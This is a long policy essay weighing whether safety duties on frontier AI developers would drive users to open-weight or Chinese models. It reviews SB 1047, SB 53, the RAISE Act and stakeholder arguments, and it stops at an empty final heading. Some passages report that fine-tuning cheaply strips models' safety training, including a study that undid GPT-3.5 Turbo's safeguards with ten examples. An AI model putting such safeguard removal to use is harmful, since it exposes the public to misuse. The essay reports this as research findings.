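# Would Rules on Leading AI Developers Push Users to Open-Weight and Foreign Models?

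## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Legislators in California and the European Union have written safety rules that apply only to the companies building the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Supporters of such rules want to prevent rare but very large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Opponents have raised many objections. One, the substitution argument, is that if the rules make the leading models more expensive, slower to arrive or less helpful, people will switch to less-tested models, and the public will end up less safe than before.

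The rules in question are frontier duties, legal obligations that fall only on developers of the most capable or most expensive models. A demanding example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. According to Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, it would have required developers to publish a redacted safety protocol, assess before release whether a model could cause a mass-casualty event or a comparable disaster, keep the ability to shut down models under their control, report safety incidents, and pay an outside auditor every year. California later adopted a lighter law, SB 53. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) lists a published safety framework, reports of critical incidents to the state's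 emergency office, whistleblower protection, and a civil penalty for noncompliance. It does not mention audits or shutdown. Both SB 1047 and SB 53 impose frontier duties, but a developer's customers would probably have far less reason to notice SB 53.

The dispute has run as follows:

- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- January 2025: the Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a freely downloadable model whose performance the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates as comparable to that of OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks.
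- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- June 2026: the US Commerce Department bars foreigners from using the two newest models of the US developer Anthropic, which, as Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported, then switches them off for everyone.

### Closed, open-weight and fine-tuned models

Training an AI model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Users of a closed model, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, don't have its weights and can use it only through its developer's service or a licensed host. Because every request passes through the company's systems, the company can filter requests, monitor accounts, fix the model quickly or withdraw it. The model's safeguards consist of filters, account monitoring and training to refuse harmful requests.

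An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a somewhat stricter definition, which also requires the developer to supply the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model reads), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. Calling such models "open source" is common but usually wrong, because most developers withhold the training code and data, and some, like Meta with its Llama models, attach restrictive licences.

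For safety, the important difference is that the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies after release, and a fix reaches only the users who choose to install it. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops casual users from finding it, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a determined person can still get a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Users can also remove the safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already trained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable them.

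The usual way to do this is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on additional data, often at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Most fine-tuning is benign. A firm may want a model that drafts contracts in its house style, or a university may want one that handles a language with few speakers. Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning as a service but keep the weights on their own machines, so a fine-tuned model is not necessarily open-weight.

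The last alternative users might move to is foreign models, which in this debate nearly always means Chinese ones. These groups of alternatives overlap heavily. The Hill reported that within days of R1's release, developers had shared more than 500 variations of it, with five times as many downloads as the original. Perplexity, an American search company, altered R1 so that it would summarise the Tiananmen Square massacre, and offered the result to its own customers. The altered model is open-weight, fine-tuned, and Chinese in origin, but an American company runs it.

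Cases like Perplexity's show why "foreign" and "open" raise different worries. People who type questions into a Chinese company's own app send their text to that company. If they instead run the company's published weights at home or on a rented American server, the company receives nothing, so the worry about data largely goes away. This holds even for models far too large for a personal computer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* notes that users can run it on computing power leased from cloud providers. But hosting the weights in the United States does not remove whatever the developer trained into them, which may include censored answers, weak refusals or, at worst, a hidden flaw.

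The worry about openness, by contrast, applies to models from any country. Nobody can recall the open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025, or those from Moonshot. Writing for the Atlantic Council, the lawyer JP Schnapper-Casteras asked how a ban on Chinese open models would treat an American company running one on local servers, a version that a US startup had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. These questions are hard to answer because "Chinese" describes where a model came from but not who runs it now. For the substitution argument, this means that a count of users who moved to "Chinese models" does not by itself show which danger, if any, they took on.

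### Five links, all of which must hold

A compact version of the argument appeared in War on the Rocks, in an article on making the hosts of open-weight models liable for harm, which warned that "every compliance layer risks imposing friction" that drives developers toward less regulated options. Applied to frontier duties, that thought contains five separate claims:

1. The duty makes the leading models worse for users.
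2. Users notice.
3. They move to the alternatives, and not to another regulated model or to no model at all.
4. The alternatives are less safe for the uses that move.
5. The law does not cover the alternatives.

The argument fails if any one of these claims is false. A duty can be expensive without changing anything customers see, as when a company pays for an audit out of its profits. The product can also get slightly worse without customers noticing, as when a release slips by two weeks and they never knew the planned date.

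Where users go depends a good deal on which companies the rule covers. A developer of AI products can choose from dozens of models, as Stanford HAI observes, and several of them come from large regulated companies. If the government acts against a single company, its customers can switch to a regulated competitor. They have much less reason to do so when a duty applies to all the leading developers, which makes open-weight and foreign models relatively more attractive. In this respect, the argument is stronger against a general law than against an order aimed at one firm.

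The claim about safety needs the qualification "for the uses that move", which people tend to leave out. Suppose a law firm moves its contract summaries to an open-weight model with weak refusals. The model may well be easier to misuse, but the firm isn't misusing it, so the public loses little, though the firm may lose if the summaries are less accurate. The public could lose much more if the people who move are those the regulated model had been refusing for good reason.

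Rules on leading AI developers can also cover open-weight and foreign models. SB 1047 set its thresholds by training cost and computing power, so it would have regulated companies including Meta, a leading publisher of open weights. Just Security and Tech Policy Press have published proposals to test all sufficiently capable models, whether or not the developer releases the weights. Such a rule would remove the gap in legal coverage, but it would be harder to enforce against a file that anyone can copy.

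Some well-known objections use only part of the chain. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or worse. This objection concerns what the law leaves out and would stand even if no users switched models, so it supports the claims about safety and coverage but is not evidence that users would switch.

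The argument needs all five claims to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. Someone who gave each claim an 80 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would give the whole argument about 33 per cent. That figure is only an illustration, because the claims are not independent. For example, pulling a model from the market both makes it worse for users and ensures that they notice. The claims are also matters of degree. A few users will leave under almost any rule, so what matters is the diversion share, the fraction of the use of regulated models that moves to the alternatives because of the rule. Even if all five claims hold, they show only that the rule adds some harm, and it backfires only if that harm is larger than the harm it prevents.

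### How a duty could reach users

A frontier duty might make a model worse for its users by raising its price, delaying its release, adding refusals or access checks, or leading the developer to withdraw it entirely. These effects differ greatly in strength.

Opponents of regulation most naturally argue that rules would push users away by raising prices, since testing and audits cost money. Developers charge business customers by the token, a unit of text of about three quarters of an English word, and could in principle pass the expense on. How much they would pass on depends on the kind of expense. An annual audit fee stays the same however many requests customers send, so for a large developer it adds very little to the cost of each request. The cost of a filter that inspects every request grows with the number of requests.

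Delay would come from duties like the pre-release assessment in SB 1047. During the assessment, users keep their current model and wait some weeks or months for the improved one. The alternatives gain from the delay only if one becomes better than the current model, or good enough and cheaper, during that time.

Refusals and access checks affect users more unevenly. A developer with a legal duty to guard against misuse may tighten its filters, which will then block some legitimate work. Security researchers and biologists might run into this daily, though most people would never notice. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) acknowledges that many users found the safeguards on its Fable 5 model too broad, and that requiring customers' data to be kept for 30 days caused real problems with those customers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*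 (2026) reports that hosted models blocked the company's analysis of a break-in, so it ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines instead. In both cases the developers had set the restrictions themselves. The cases show that restrictions can push users to other models, but not how much a legal duty would add to what developers do anyway.

Withdrawing a model differs from the other effects a rule can have because every user has to act at once. The June 2026 order had this effect until the Commerce Department lifted it at the end of the month, according to a notice from Anthropic that Willison (2026) reproduced. That order was an export control, unrelated to publishing safety plans or reporting incidents, but a frontier duty could also force a withdrawal in an extreme case. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) describes a version of SB 1047 that forbade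 the release of a model with an "unreasonable risk" of causing critical harm. A withdrawal may also have effects after access returns. An article in Lawfare argued that other governments learn not to depend on American models when access can vanish overnight. Reactions to a withdrawal are poor evidence of what users would do if a developer only had to publish a document or file a report.

### A parallel from chemistry, and two neighbouring claims

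Chemical regulators call a similar problem regrettable substitution. *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances* describes it as replacing a hazardous substance with a similar one that is also hazardous or has not been tested broadly enough. For example, manufacturers removed the hormone-disrupting chemical bisphenol A from many plastics and sometimes replaced it with bisphenol S. *Bisphenol S and F* (Rochester and Bolden, 2015) reviewed 32 studies and found that the substitutes' hormonal potency was of the same order of magnitude as bisphenol A's.

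The parallel fits some channels better than others. A manufacturer that stops using bisphenol A still needs a replacement, and a close chemical relative is convenient because production can continue much as before. Users are in a similar position when a model is withdrawn. But most frontier duties leave the original product on sale, so users who dislike the new terms can accept them instead of switching.

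Two other claims are often made alongside the substitution argument. One is that companies would leave the state. During the fight over SB 1047, the venture capital firm a16z warned of a chilling effect on AI investment and expansion in California. This is a separate concern from substitution, because a developer that moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Texas could keep selling the same model to the same customers. California would lose jobs and tax revenue, but no user would have switched to a less-tested model.

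The other claim is that rival countries would overtake the United States. Goldman reports that critics of SB 1047 said it would let China take the lead in AI development. This is a prediction about who will build the best models some years from now, and the rules would affect that through investment and the pace of research. Users can switch to a Chinese model that is cheap and good enough even while American laboratories are well ahead. The two claims are related because a stronger Chinese model is a more tempting alternative. But Chinese laboratories could close the gap for unrelated reasons, so their progress would not show that a reporting duty in California had caused any users to switch.

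## The case that burdens push users to less-tested models

In 2024, most opponents of SB 1047 argued that companies would leave California and that China would gain. Few mentioned users. But their statements, together with a 2026 paper on open-weight models, provide enough material to build close to the strongest version of the argument that regulatory burdens would push users to less-tested models.

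The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Senator Wiener that Chinese developers are close behind American ones, and that a business relying on a regulated model could suddenly lose it if the state ordered a shutdown. The case also assumes that California can't keep unregulated models out, because, as the members of Congress Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) pointed out, Californians can download models published in another state. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting access moves activity from places that someone can at least partly audit to places with minimal oversight. If all of this is right, a duty on frontier developers leaves the dangerous capabilities available and takes away the public's best chance of noticing when someone misuses them.

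None of these people made the whole argument, and some opponents of the bill would have rejected parts of it. For example, the AI Alliance, a coalition that campaigns for open AI, holds that open models are more secure than closed ones.

### What the opponents of SB 1047 predicted

Andreessen Horowitz's letter of 2 August 2024 was mainly about developers. The firm warned that the bill could drive them to other states or countries, including China, and called the risk acute because the bill would apply even to a developer that never sold its model. It also argued that a state's laws apply only within its borders, so a company could escape the bill by moving. The firm mentioned customers when it warned about shutdowns, but didn't say what they would use instead.

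In June, Midha (2024), a partner at the firm, had predicted in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* that liability would "drive AI development underground or offshore". This is close to a claim about safety, since underground development would presumably get less testing. But Midha worried that the United States would lose out, and the people he expected to move were founders and researchers.

The large AI companies had even less to say about users. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a Meta vice president, Rob Sherman, complaining of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and of a duty to meet standards that did not exist. Google, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), claimed that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places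 to develop and deploy AI. OpenAI (2024) wanted the federal government to regulate instead, and feared that engineers would leave the state. It also repeated Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might "simply not release models in California". That would affect users directly, but OpenAI presented it as a threat to the state's technological lead.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li expected the bill to hurt universities and small developers in particular. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) was most alarmed that the bill did not address harms such as bias and deepfakes, but she also objected to its "kill switch", the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on something that might later disappear, and that students would lose the open models they learn from.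 Marcus, who supported the bill, replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the requirement did not apply to open models outside the original developer's control. Li expected these users to go without, and did not say they would turn to something less safe.

Lofgren and Eshoo came closest to the substitution argument. On 19 August they wrote to the Speaker of the California Assembly that a state restriction on publishing capable modified models would not stop people publishing them elsewhere. They argued that the bill would therefore have "minimal effect" on anyone trying to build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. This implies that the bill would achieve little, not that it would do harm. For it to do harm, people who had been using a safer model would have to switch to the downloaded one, and Lofgren and Eshoo did not claim that they would.

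Opponents of SB 1047 predicted some movement in the opposite direction, towards closed models. They warned in a letter that the bill would give developers a reason to keep highly capable models closed. The AI Alliance also feared that it would "increase reliance on proprietary systems". If these opponents were right, the bill would have moved some users towards more closely supervised models. They had reasons to dislike that, including less competition and fewer outsiders able to inspect the models. But the bill could not have made startups depend on closed models and also pushed those same startups to open ones, unless the open models came from somewhere the bill did not reach.

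### Newsom's objection needs no switching

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 would have imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, without considering whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He based his warning about a false sense of security on this objection, so the warning would apply even if no customer switched models.

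His objection and the substitution argument call for different remedies. Someone who agrees with Newsom can keep the rules for large models and add rules for small dangerous ones, but if the substitution argument is right, each new rule could send more people to models the rules don't cover. Newsom seems to have leaned towards more regulation of some kind. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that the state has no role in national security risks from AI. A year later he signed SB 53, which again puts its duties on the leading developers, so he evidently didn't think the false sense of security ruled out every law of this type.

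The objections reinforce each other if both are true, because a rule that pushes people towards small models does more damage if those models are dangerous.

### European complaints

Like Newsom, Gomes criticizes a gap in coverage, in his case in the EU AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings stricter duties for its developer, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Gomes notes that models small enough to run on a user's own hardware may fall below that line. Someone who modifies an existing model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification is significant, and stripping out safeguards takes very little computing power.

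In the California debate, Andreessen Horowitz cited as a warning Apple's and Meta's announcements that they would hold AI products back from the EU because of its regulations. Lofgren made the same point about Meta in a letter of 7 August 2024, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. Meta had decided not to release a multimodal version of its Llama model (one that handles more than text) in the EU.

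These announcements are weak evidence about frontier duties. The news report that Andreessen Horowitz cited for Apple attributed the possible delay to the EU's "big tech law", the Digital Markets Act, which deals with competition. Both announcements came about a year before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The announcements do show that a large company will sometimes withhold a product from a place whose rules it dislikes, which supports the first link in the chain.

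Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz complained much more about competitiveness than safety. They warned that Californians might miss out on new technology, as Europeans had. Neither claimed that Europeans had turned to less-tested models as a result.

### Fewer Western open models, more Chinese ones

Meta's decision is still interesting, because Llama was an open-weight model. A European startup that wanted to run such a model on its own machines could not simply replace it with ChatGPT. This is the starting point for the supply-side version of the substitution argument, which has four steps:

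1. A law makes the company that trained a model liable for what other people do with it.
2. The company can't control copies after release, so it stops publishing weights.
3. Some users need weights, because they want to modify a model or keep their data on their own machines, and a closed service is no use to them.
4. They take the open weights that remain on offer, which are mostly Chinese.

Opponents of SB 1047 argued for the first two steps. Lofgren wrote that the "natural response" to such liability would be to stop releasing open models. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* explained why the early text was difficult for open developers. The bill counted a model as hazardous even if the dangerous ability appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned it, and fine-tuning can add almost any ability. The bill also required a shutdown control that would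 halt the model and everything derived from it, which a developer cannot provide for copies on other people's computers. Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged that later amendments softened the bill, but they still opposed it.

The third step also had some support in 2024. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported that critics feared Meta might stop releasing weights, which would hurt the many startups that cannot afford to train a model from scratch.

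None of these opponents took the fourth step. The AI Alliance expected compliance costs to deprive small companies of models, and did not suggest that they would turn to Chinese ones instead. That was a fairly natural assumption, since DeepSeek's R1 was still months away. The Alliance conceded that no openly available model had yet reached the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, but worried about future models, saying the bill seemed intended to "freeze open-source AI development at the 2024 level". With hindsight, the fourth step would follow from such a freeze, because if American open models had stopped improving in 2024 while Chinese ones carried on, anyone who needed a good open model would have had an obvious reason to switch.

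This version addresses a weak point in the ordinary argument, which is that a customer annoyed with one regulated closed model can usually switch to another. A user who needs the weights cannot do that once Western developers stop publishing them.

On the other hand, the loss of safety per user is probably smaller than when someone leaves a monitored service. A firm that replaces Llama with a Chinese model such as Alibaba's Qwen goes from one downloadable model to another. It could have removed the safeguards from either, and neither developer would have seen what it was doing. The switch might still matter a good deal, because the public loses whatever Meta's testing and training did better and faces the dangers that come with the new model's origin, such as a hidden flaw.

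The supply-side version is hard to test directly because Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and no Western developer has faced its liability. Yet the predicted outcome has largely happened anyway. a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* reports that in January 2026 Qwen passed 700 million downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and became the most widely adopted open AI system in the world. The firm concluded that China leads in open models even if American companies lead in closed ones. In the summer of 2026 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Meta had stepped back from open models and that France's Mistral was largely alone among Western companies in championing them. China did lead in open models, though "largely alone" is a little strong, since OpenAI had released open weights in August 2025.

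So liability of the kind SB 1047 proposed was not necessary to produce China's lead in open models. It could still have widened that lead. Perhaps Meta would have retreated sooner, or OpenAI would have decided that its 2025 release was too risky. We can't know what would have happened if Newsom had signed the bill. But anyone who blames regulation of developers for China's position in open models has to explain why it grew so strong after the most demanding American proposal had failed.

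### Gomes's open-weight paradox

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, gives the fullest account of where displaced users would go. In an April 2026 paper, he argues that when a government severely restricts access to AI models and offers no supervised alternative, the likely results are that people use AI through unapproved, informal channels, countries depend more on foreign cloud companies, and demand moves to providers outside Western rules.

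He is thinking particularly of poorer countries. Few of them can train a leading model, and by a count he cites, only 39 countries host public cloud regions. For a ministry or university without the right chips, a small open-weight model on an ordinary server may be the only way to use AI without sending its data abroad. If a restriction removes that model, the remaining choices are a foreign service or an unofficial copy.

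His main addition to the substitution argument is that problems become harder to see when users move to local models. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on consumer hardware, and a model that runs on someone's laptop leaves no record with any company. A government that pushes users toward such models may therefore see fewer reported problems even if just as many occur. This part of his reasoning would also apply to frontier duties, if they did cause many users to leave.

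But Gomes is writing about limits on open-weight models, while duties on frontier developers mostly leave both open and closed models available. He also says that displacement depends on the policy. In his middle scenario, a government restricts access but offers monitored cloud services at subsidised prices, and a larger share of activity stays where someone can audit it. Most of these duties are closer to that scenario than to the one he warns about, because the regulated model stays on sale and works much as before.

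His evidence for displacement is indirect and includes a case of chip smuggling. In 2025 the US Department of Justice broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors past export controls. The case shows that some buyers will break the law to get a product the government has forbidden them, but it is weak evidence about customers who can still buy the product legally from a company that has had to publish a safety plan.

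Another piece of evidence is a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, conducted by the research firm Gartner between March and May 2025. In 69 per cent of their organisations, the leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The figure does not separate suspicion from evidence. It also concerns workplace bans, and the prohibited tool could easily have been ChatGPT or another leading closed model, which is the sort of product that frontier duties cover.

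Gomes also mentions that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Users therefore have many alternatives, but these accumulated while access to the leading models was mostly unrestricted, so restrictions can't be the main reason they exist.

One of his points weakens the substitution argument. He cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with as few as ten hostile examples and for less than $0.20. They also undid the safety training of an open Llama model. If a closed model's safeguards can fail that cheaply for a customer with fine-tuning access, that customer gives up less protection by moving to open weights. The closed developer can still inspect the training examples and cancel the account, which the publisher of open weights cannot do.

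### The argument after the June 2026 order

After the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to block foreigners from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, users began to make part of this argument themselves. Dawn reported that OpenAI soon accepted a similar limit, under which each customer for GPT-5.6, then its latest model, would need the government's approval. To companies that had built products on these systems, it now looked as if Washington could take away their access.

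Oren Michels, who runs the startup Barndoor AI, told the newspaper that depending on a single frontier model makes a product much less reliable if that model can suddenly disappear. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of the music company Stems Labs, who had been using Fable, compared it to a drug after Anthropic withdrew it. He called the episode "a powerful moment" for seeing open models as an alternative. Around the same time, the Chinese company Zhipu released a strong open model, GLM-5.2. The analyst Andrew Curran observed that a free model was putting pressure on American companies' prices just as access to their products looked uncertain.

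This is a better argument about switching than any the bill's opponents made in 2024, because Michels and Mengad are customers describing their own reasons, and reliability is a stronger motive than irritation with a company's paperwork. It is also a narrower argument, because the loss of a model unsettled them, and few frontier duties would cause that. Michels did not recommend leaving the closed developers. He advised flexibility and said that companies no longer buy from only one supplier. Dawn also noted that open models had already been gaining users because closed ones kept getting more expensive.

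Mengad saw no safety risk in Chinese models and thought the fears about them were more emotional than rational. If he is right, users who switch to these models lose little safety, and the substitution argument fails at its fourth link. But if he is wrong, his confidence is a reason for concern, because people who see no danger in an alternative will not hesitate to adopt it.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, doubted that Chinese open-weight models would remain an alternative. He told Dawn that if models as capable as Mythos are dangerous, China will not want them to be open either. Beijing could then make the best Chinese models unavailable to users who had switched to them to escape another government's decisions.

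## The case that frontier duties would move few users

Supporters of frontier duties have said little about whether users would switch models, mainly because opponents seldom raised the issue. In the summer of 2024, Wiener was defending SB 1047 against the charge that it would drive AI companies out of California. His defence is also relevant to switching, because if the bill required as little of developers as he claimed, their customers would have had hardly any reason to leave.

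### What SB 1047 asked of developers

Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, told the startup accelerator and the venture capital firm that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The large laboratories had already promised publicly to do the testing it required, he wrote, and the emergency shutdown applied only to models still under the developer's control. He also denied that the bill created much new liability. Anyone harmed by a model can already sue its developer under ordinary tort law. Under SB 1047 only the Attorney General could sue, and only if a developer neglected its safety evaluation or precautions and a catastrophe followed. (The June text also let the Attorney General act on an imminent threat to public safety, so this was slightly too generous to the bill.)

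The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had taken the same view in June, calling the requirements "not onerous" for much the same reasons. It noted that the most advanced models at the time had used roughly a tenth of the computing power needed to fall under the bill, so users would have felt the bill's effects only with the next generation of models. The committee also rewrote the shutdown clause to exempt modified versions and other "derivatives" that the developer did not control. Andreessen Horowitz objected that the original model still had no such exemption. But the committee's text counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a copy on someone else's computer would apparently have been exempt.

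Supporters of the later laws made similar arguments. Encode (2025), an advocacy group that backed SB 53, noted that large developers had voluntarily committed to addressing the risks they warn about. New York's RAISE Act puts safety duties on the largest developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). The act's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, summed up the duty as "design your own safety plan and stick to it" in Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025).

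Bores came closest to addressing switching in *The RAISE Act*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, where he said of the bill, "I don't think this is going to change behavior". The bill concerned harms of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or automated crime. As far as he could tell, no product then on sale posed such a risk, and no company's board would want one that did. If developers carry on as before, the bill gives users no new reason to switch.

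The trouble with this reply is that a law protects nobody if it doesn't change what developers do. Wiener and Bores both answered that voluntary promises weaken under competition. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, Bores imagined a company that tests for six months, loses market share to a rival that tests for three, and cuts its own testing the next time. A law would stop that. But then the duty matters most when a developer badly wants to release early, which is also when customers would notice the wait. So supporters can't easily claim that a testing duty would go unnoticed when it matters. Their case is stronger for duties such as protecting model weights from theft, which could improve safety a good deal without customers noticing.

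### Cheap tests and vague liability

The simplest reason to expect little switching is that testing costs little compared with training a leading model, or with what the developer earns from selling it. In a critical article, *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) estimated that complying with the RAISE Act would take about one full-time employee in the first year. Even if that employee cost a million dollars, that would be 1 per cent of the $100 million that a company must have spent on training frontier models before the bill treats it as a large developer. Rinehart got his estimate by asking language models to read the bill, and he suspects that official projections for such laws run low. His estimate is also in hours, so it leaves out computing and auditors' fees. Still, the true cost would have to be many times higher before customers noticed it in their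 bills.

In a coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024), opponents called compliance with SB 1047 "expensive and time-consuming for many AI companies". But few companies could spend $100 million on one model, and those that could were the best able to pay for compliance.

Andreessen Horowitz's better objection was that developers could not tell what the bill required. The bill asked for "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but said only that this did not mean certainty. The penalty was up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, or up to $10 million and $30 million for a $100 million model, and a court could also order a shutdown. A company's lawyers might well advise it to delay the model or to refuse many more requests than the law required. Users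 would notice these precautions, though no estimate of compliance costs would include them.

This was a fair criticism of the bill as it stood in early August 2024, but the final version was milder. Kohler records that legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", removed the criminal penalties for perjury and allowed less enforcement before any harm had occurred. Reasonable care is a familiar legal standard, though accountableai conceded in *SB 1047*, a newsletter post defending the bill, that some uncertainty about compliance remained.

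Andreessen Horowitz also disputed Wiener's point about existing lawsuits, arguing that contracts between developers and users often block negligence claims. The rule it cited covers purely economic losses. Victims of a biological attack would suffer much more than economic loss, and most would have no contract with the developer, so the rule seems to give the firm's argument little support.

The fear of liability probably weighs most on companies that publish open weights, as the Assembly committee itself noticed. Under the June text, the original developer stayed responsible for a model until someone fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that brought a model under the bill. Yet OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples. The committee questioned whether a developer could guarantee safety across all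 the fine-tuning in between, writing, "It is not clear that this is possible." The final bill shifted responsibility to anyone who spent $10 million on fine-tuning, which still left the original developer responsible for modifications that cost less.

Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Bores for the podcast, raised the same worry about the RAISE Act and Meta's future Llama models. Bores replied that the bill was neutral between open and closed models, and that legislators could amend it if it started shutting down open development. That is a reasonable promise, but by making it Bores concedes that the risk exists. The claim that testing is cheap is therefore a much better reply to the ordinary substitution argument than to the supply-side version about open weights.

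### Where dissatisfied users would go

Even a duty that annoyed customers would not necessarily drive them to a less-tested model. Many could switch to another leading developer under the same duty, or stay with the same company and use a cheaper model. The law might not cover the cheaper model if it cost too little to train, but the company would still filter requests and monitor accounts. The public would lose much less protection than if the customer had downloaded a model with no safeguards.

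Bores's story about the two companies relies on this kind of movement. The company that tests longer loses customers to another leading developer, and a common rule would remove the rival's advantage. Opponents can add a third company that the law doesn't cover, which tests for one month and may gain customers from both of the others.

How many customers move to open-weight or foreign models depends on what they dislike about the regulated ones. If one company releases its model late, the obvious alternative is a regulated competitor that already sells a better one. If every regulated company refuses the same kind of request, switching between them doesn't help. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model after its break-in because hosted models refused its requests. Closed substitutes therefore address concerns about price and delay much better than concerns about refusals.

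Some opponents also exaggerate how free Chinese developers are. In a post defending SB 1047, accountableai pointed out that China's regulators already required developers of large language models to pass extensive tests before deployment. But accountableai attributed this partly to official fears about political content and public opinion, and a model could pass a test for those without anyone checking whether it helps people make weapons.

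### Testing as a selling point

A duty might even attract customers. Banks, hospitals and governments have a lot to lose from a bad supplier, and their purchasing departments can rely on a published safety plan or an outside audit. They may turn down a cheaper alternative that lacks these.

The best support for this case comes from an analogy with computer security. Bores compared the RAISE Act's proposed audits to SOC 2, in which outside auditors examine how a company protects its systems. He said that every company the bill would cover already demands SOC 2 of its own vendors, so at least some of those companies' customers probably want similar assurance from them. The analogy does not show, however, that anyone has chosen a model because its developer published a safety plan.

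The response to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is weaker evidence. Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers decided to sign it. *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (Gounardes, 2025), a joint statement by Bores and the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, welcomed that decision and argued that it showed businesses could live with such safeguards. The signatures do suggest that these developers did not expect to lose many customers. But the AI Act applied to them whether they signed or not, and the Code gave them a way to show that they complied, so their decision is little evidence of what buyers wanted.

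Even if testing helps developers sell their models, they may still need a law to make them do it, partly because buyers can't judge a safety claim when every company sets its own tests and can drop them quietly. A common duty could make claims easier to compare if the tests are good. However, Lofgren and Eshoo said that the standards and evaluations SB 1047 relied on were "significantly underdeveloped". Andreessen Horowitz predicted that lawyers would have companies list every conceivable risk, which would make the documents less informative. It cited research on financial reporting which found that, beyond a certain point, more disclosure is associated with worse decisions by analysts.

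A hospital that chooses a regulated model because it comes with an audit report was unlikely to build a weapon with an unregulated one anyway. Keeping such customers lowers the diversion share but probably does little to avert the catastrophes that frontier duties are meant to prevent.

### The strongest models come first

Supporters can also accept that a fair number of users would move but argue that this matters little. If the most dangerous abilities appear first in the strongest models, a duty on those models would still cover those abilities, even if millions of people switch to other models for emails and homework.

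Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in April that outsiders could not try Anthropic's Mythos model, and that China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. He also said the leading companies were holding a backlog of thousands of newly found software vulnerabilities. Users had no open-weight equivalent to switch to at that point. A rule on how Mythos was tested and its weights guarded would have applied to the only developer with those abilities, and better security would also have made it harder for a stolen copy to become an alternative.

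Opponents reply that this advantage is short-lived because strong capabilities reach open models within months. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute testified in 2025 that he was "stunned" by how fast China had caught up, only ten months after telling another committee that America was lucky to be firmly ahead. Supporters of SB 1047 had anticipated this. The Assembly committee quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that a few actors would control the most advanced systems at first but that the systems "may rapidly proliferate".

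A few months can still be valuable if governments and companies use them. Tests on the leading model may show governments what freely available models will soon be able to do, and software companies can repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools. That benefit does not depend on keeping any users. It is probably greater for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because companies can patch software much faster than health authorities can develop and distribute a vaccine. A duty confined to the frontier mostly delays attackers, since a patient one can wait for an open model.

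### A rule has to start somewhere

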